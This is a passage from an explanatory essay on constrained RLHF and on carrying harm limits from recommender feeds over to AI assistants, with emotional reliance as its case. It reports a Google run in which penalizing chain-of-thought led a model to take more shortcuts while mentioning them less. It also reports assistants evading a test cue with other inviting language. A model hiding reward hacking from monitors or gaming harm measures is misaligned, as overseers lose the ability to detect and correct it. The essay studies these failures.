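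The average cost can still meet the limit when some answers are harmful. If nine answers have a cost of −4 and a tenth has a cost of 6, the average is −3, which meets the last round's limit because the nine very safe answers offset the harmful one.

Constraints can also limit the reward itself. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studies the point beyond which a higher reward score goes with worse human ratings. Its method adjusts the weight on each reward model during training to keep its score below that point. For Meta's assistant, this would mean raising the predicted number of hearts only until the needless goodbyes began.

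### Newer methods and their use in practice

Many developers now use a training method called GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds limits to this method. Each answer with a violation counts as 1 and every other answer counts as 0, so a limit of 0.01 means that at most 1% of answers may contain a violation. Very safe answers therefore cannot offset a harmful one.

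For each answer, the method calculates how far its reward R and its violations C₁, C₂ and so on are from the group's average, in standard deviations. Call these values Z. The training signal is:

λ_R × Z_R − λ₁ × Z₁ − λ₂ × Z₂ − …

The λ for each limit rises and falls with violations of that limit, as in Safe RLHF. Suppose the reward and the violations have the same λ, but the reward has a standard deviation of 10 and the violations have a standard deviation of 0.5. If engineers add the raw values and then standardize the total, the reward has 20 times the influence of the violations. Standardizing each part before adding them gives them equal influence, so a change in λ has the intended effect.

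In a test on school mathematics problems, a model with seven billion parameters was trained to write short solutions, with constraints to keep the answers correct and properly formatted. It got 88.7% of the answers right. When trained with GDPO, an earlier method for balancing several rewards, it got 76.8% right, with solutions half as long. An older constrained method reached 89.1%, but its solutions were longer and it needed an additional trained model.

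The new method did not always meet its safety limits. In a driving simulation, the target was for at least 99% of trips to meet each safety rule. On difficult test scenes, the car stayed on the drivable area in 92.8% of cases, up from 78.9% before this training, and avoided at-fault collisions in 95.7%. Rare harms are also difficult for a method that compares answers within a group. If 1% of answers are harmful and each group has eight answers, about 92% of groups contain no harmful answer and provide no information about the limit.

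*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applies the method to simulated clinical decisions. It blocks inadmissible actions outright, as an eligibility filter would. But it warns that the constrained training does not guarantee safety, so it reports the resulting safety levels directly.

Other recent methods change the type of limit or the cost of enforcing it:

- *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) handles several limits at once, each with its own λ.
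- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty but applies it only above the threshold.
- *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) aims to reduce the memory and computing cost of Safe RLHF, which requires training three models.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost as it writes. It also describes a related method, HC-RLHF, that replaces the limit on average cost with one that must hold with high confidence.

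The choice of which quantity to limit matters here, as in a launch review. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) maximizes safety and sets a minimum for helpfulness. In an experiment with two candidate answers per prompt, average helpfulness had to be at least −0.647. It started at −0.887 and reached −0.629 on test data, while the safety score improved from −1.90 to −1.60. Both scores came from reward models, so the result does not show that people would find the answers safer.

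None of these papers reports a deployed assistant trained with a self-adjusting λ. Meta's heart experiment came closest, because it used a variant of the company's Constrained Generative Policy Optimization. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) explains that this framework uses rules and language models to check whether answers satisfy constraints. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) adds that it caps how far the model may move from its starting point. But Han and colleagues gave hearts, helpfulness and safety fixed weights, and left firmer constraints on gaming hearts to future work. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update likewise describes the relative weights of reward signals and mentions no numerical limit on harm. Either company may use such limits without publishing them.

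## Which recommender methods carry over to assistants

A feed's operator can label a video once and use the label for every viewer, but an assistant's developer can't label answers in advance because the assistant writes each one on request. Harm can also build up over weeks of conversation even when every answer looks acceptable. Both problems make harm limits harder to apply to assistants than to feeds. However, a developer can train an assistant to follow written principles in situations nobody has labelled, which is impossible with a model that only predicts likes and reports.

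| Method | Does it carry over? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Measured harm signal | Yes, with more uncertainty | Score conversations and people's habits, not only answers |
| Penalty | Partly | Check the behaviour with a measure that training doesn't touch |
| Exclusion | Yes, if one answer shows the harm | Train refusals and check drafts |
| Self-adjusting weights | In training experiments | Adjust them during training, or use them to choose among drafts |
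| Limits on repeated exposure | Yes, but with little evidence so far | Count per person, and change the answers instead of replacing an item |
| Launch guardrails | Yes, almost unchanged | Fix the test and the threshold in advance |
| Outside audit | Partly | Simulate users, and get data on real conversations from developers |

### Measuring harm in conversations

Automated grading lets a developer check far more text than human raters could read. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) applies it to emotional reliance, which includes exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026),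 so the same share would be at least 1.5 million people.

These judgments are uncertain even for experts. Clinicians who rated answers about mental health, suicide and reliance agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen between "desirable" and "undesirable" at random.

A low failure rate per answer can also add up to a high failure rate per conversation. If 1% of answers are harmful and the failures are independent, a conversation with 100 answers has a 63% chance of including at least one harmful answer. OpenAI therefore tests long conversations separately, and reported over 95% reliability on a difficult test set about self-harm and suicide.

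### When a penalty hides the problem

A harm penalty in a feed changes which posts people see, and creators may later learn to evade it. An assistant can learn to evade a penalty during training, because the penalty changes the model that produces the answers.

Google observed this in a small training run separate from its production models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as a shortcut that earns a high score without solving the task. In this run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model used terms related to cheating 61% less, but features that suggest cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't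 mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the same 26% rise. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from 11 to 46. Anyone counting only the terms would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run in which the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the penalized run. Google uses this example to explain why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

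The run was about cheating on tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about emotional harm. But a penalty on phrases such as "I'll miss you" could fail in the same way if the model learned to encourage attachment with different wording. A developer can still use penalties if it keeps at least one measure of harm out of training.

### Refusals, drafts and adjustable weights

Exclusion works best when the harm is visible in a single answer. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested OpenAI's new version of ChatGPT for teenagers with more than 4,000 prompts. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that it reliably refused explicit sexual role-play, although the group rated the product an "unacceptable risk" overall.

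A request that looks harmless by itself is harder to exclude. In a large test of mental health conversations published in August 2026, the research organisation Transluce found that recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but would still help with creative writing when details suggested that the story was about the user's own suicide. A filter that blocked the topic would stop these requests, but it would also block novelists.

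An assistant also has to offer something in place of what it withholds. A feed can show another video, but an assistant that only refuses may leave a distressed person without help. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to suggest crisis lines and other people to talk to, and sends some sensitive conversations to safer models.

YouTube's form of self-adjusting weights is harder to transfer to assistants. YouTube can change a ranking weight overnight because the weight is outside the trained models. An assistant's reward weights act during training, so changing them requires retraining it. The published methods that adjust λ during training are still experimental.

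A developer could get closer to YouTube's system by having the assistant write four drafts of each answer and send the one that scores highest on reward minus λ times predicted harm. Engineers could then adjust λ every day without retraining the assistant. The assistant would have to generate about four times as much text, and the method wouldn't help when all four drafts had the same fault, which is likely if the fault comes from training.

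### A limit on emotional reliance

Emotional reliance is a useful test case because OpenAI already measures it before launches. The score is the share of answers to difficult test conversations that stay within the company's policy on unhealthy attachment. The table combines scores from two OpenAI documents published 16 days apart, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025).

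| Model | Score published in October 2025 | Score published in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 0.507 | 0.688 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | – | 0.945 |

The failure rate rose almost fourfold, from 1.4% to 5.5%, though OpenAI called the corresponding fall from 0.986 to 0.945 slight. The test consists of hard cases, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary users get such answers.

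Whether GPT-5.1 Instant passes depends on the threshold. It would have failed a minimum score of 0.98. It would have easily passed a rule that it must beat the August version, or one that allowed it to score up to five percentage points below the October version. OpenAI launched the model and promised further work, but did not name a score that would have stopped the launch.

A fixed minimum score also requires a fixed test. The August model's score differs by 0.18 between the two documents, even though OpenAI was scoring the same version of the model. OpenAI had warned that its new tests might change. A developer can improve its tests and still compare scores over time by running the old and new tests side by side for a while and keeping some conversations out of training.

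#### Average or individual

The test score is an average over answers, so it can miss reliance that develops in particular users. In a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, emotionally expressive conversations made up a large part of use for only a small group, even among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. The researchers warned that overall averages might hide effects on this group.

Simple arithmetic supports the warning. In a million weekly users, 0.15% is 1,500 people. If a new version led each of them to spend five more hours a week with the assistant, and everyone else's use stayed the same, average use would rise by 27 seconds a week.

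A limit on reliance therefore needs a count for each person, like a weekly limit on dieting videos. For example, if someone's conversations showed signs of exclusive attachment on more than five of the last 28 days, the assistant could stop inviting further conversation and say more about friends, family or professional help. Locking people out would be riskier, since some may be in crisis and have nobody else to talk to.

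Detection errors limit how strong the response can be. If the software detects 80% of the 1,500 people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag 1,200 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly. That many false flags may be acceptable when the response is a small change in tone, but not when it is an alarming message to a parent. The count also requires the company to keep a record of people's emotional state, which raises the same privacy objection as adjusting a feed to a person's vulnerability.

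#### The launch rule

A launch rule could require a minimum score on the fixed test and clear evidence from live users that reliance has not risen by more than a stated amount. The second condition is demanding because an uncertain result would delay a launch. In OpenAI's early live measurements, GPT-5.1 Instant appeared to give more undesired answers about reliance than the October version, but statistical confidence was low, so this rule would have delayed its launch.

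The uncertainty arises because the problem is rare. If 0.03% of messages show signs of attachment and 5% of those get a bad answer, there are 15 bad answers per million messages. Detecting a 20% rise four times out of five would take about 29 million answers in each group. Automated graders make this feasible for a service of ChatGPT's size, but a small A/B test would have far too few answers. The developer would also need a long-running holdout group to measure whether people had become more dependent, since even a large test would only count bad answers.

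#### Meeting the limit without reducing harm

The easiest way to meet such a limit is to remove the cue used in the test. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's teenage version had largely stopped asking the follow-up questions that prolong conversations, but used other language that invited teenagers to stay, even during simulated crises. Under a limit on follow-up questions, that version would count as a success. OpenAI disputes the findings and says the testing did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work.

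An answer can also contain the approved message and still prolong the conversation. In one of OpenAI's examples of a good response, ChatGPT tells a user who has grown attached to it that real people matter, then asks what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier. A therapist might ask this for good reasons, but a test that rewards the advice about real people would give the answer full marks whether the user then went to see a friend or kept chatting for another three hours.

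A growing service could even meet the limit without reducing attachment. If total messages doubled because people used ChatGPT more for work, the share showing attachment would fall from 0.03% to 0.015%. Measuring the share of users instead avoids this problem as long as the number of users stays the same. If it grows, the company would also have to report the absolute number of users showing attachment.

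### What outsiders can test

Assistants are easier than feeds to audit at scale. Amnesty International's automated TikTok accounts had to watch videos for hours, whereas Transluce used software to simulate 157 users in more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model versions. Recent models reinforced delusions or mania far less often, in about 2% to 36% of the relevant conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so these rates do not describe ordinary use.

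Simulated users can't show how common such conversations are or what happens to people afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymized information about real conversations, which made the simulations more realistic. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also let Transluce compare their consumer apps with the developer versions that most auditors test. The apps showed banners listing crisis resources but were not otherwise generally safer. The companies gave this access voluntarily, and a company that expected bad results could refuse.

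Auditors also have to decide how much each behaviour counts. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, scored ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. The models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable ones in only 53.1%. The rankings changed with the weights on different measures, so a company could advertise whichever weighting favoured its model. The project publishes its measures and transcripts so others can check the results.

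Even a company's own staff can find it difficult to review private conversations. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it was supposed to review. Parental alerts can also bring in a human, but when Common Sense Media's testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, they received no alerts.

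### Rules for companion chatbots

The first laws on companion chatbots, whose main service is friendship or romance, borrow from the rules for feeds. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to software and should take a break. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Since November 2025, New York has required a similar notice every three hours, but without the advice to take a break.

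The Californian reminder resembles TikTok's 60-minute prompt, which barely reduced teenagers' use, but it appears two hours later. The count of referrals has the same weakness as a count of removed videos, because it rises both when more users are in crisis and when the operator gets better at noticing them. An earlier draft of the bill came closer to regulating what operators optimize. It would have required them to prevent unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage more use, but lawmakers removed this requirement before the final vote.

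Illinois became the first American state to ban AI chatbots from working as therapists, according to eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds*. The ban resembles an eligibility filter because it excludes chatbots from a role however well they perform. It does not cover people who use an ordinary assistant as a confidant. None of these laws sets a maximum level of emotional reliance or requires companies to measure it.

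Some of OpenAI's rules for teenagers are stricter. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) reports that parents can block access during set hours and that the teenage version is not allowed to suggest it has personal feelings for the user.

### Will assistants repeat the history of feeds?

Elgan, a technology columnist, thinks the teenage version of ChatGPT proves that OpenAI knows how to make the product less harmful and leaves the harmful features on for adults because they are profitable. The Decoder is more cautious, noting that users' attachment to a product can help OpenAI turn them into paying customers. Meta chose heart reactions as a training signal partly because they correlated with retention, which also suggests a commercial motive. But the teenage version is weaker evidence of motive than Elgan suggests, since a company can reasonably give adults a choice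 that it withholds from 14-year-olds.

Selling assistants by subscription weakens the comparison with feeds, but it still gives companies a reason to encourage attachment. Each extra minute on a feed lets the platform show more advertisements. A subscriber to an assistant pays the same for ten messages as for a thousand, and the company pays for the computing power each message uses, so hours of aimless conversation lower its profit. However, Stray and colleagues note that subscription services must maximize retention, and someone who considers an assistant a friend has a strong reason to renew. Also, most people use ChatGPT without paying, and in January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements on its free and cheapest plans.

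The argument from task completion is stronger for work than for companionship. Someone who wants a program fixed can see whether it runs, and has no reason to continue the conversation once it does. A developer that trains on such results depends less on whether people liked the answer. But a lonely person who wants to talk has no task to complete, and treating a conversation as a task can be dangerous. Transluce found that many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated a person's situation as a practical task, for instance by helping to write farewell notes.

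Written principles have the best evidence. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's public guidelines, ChatGPT should respect people's real-world relationships and not affirm ungrounded beliefs linked to distress. After OpenAI clarified these goals and retrained the model in 2025, clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers about emotional reliance than with GPT-4o. In OpenAI's automated test, the failure rate fell much further, from 50% for the previous GPT-5 to 3% for the retrained model. The two comparisons use different older models, but the gap is still a reason not to rely on the automated score alone.

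Principles do not protect users if a company trains its models in ways that conflict with them. OpenAI had already published its Model Spec when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. It then promised to block launches over such problems even if users like the new version. That is roughly the reverse of TikTok's reported cap on lost viewing time. Six months later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 Instant, which scored worse on emotional reliance than the model it replaced.
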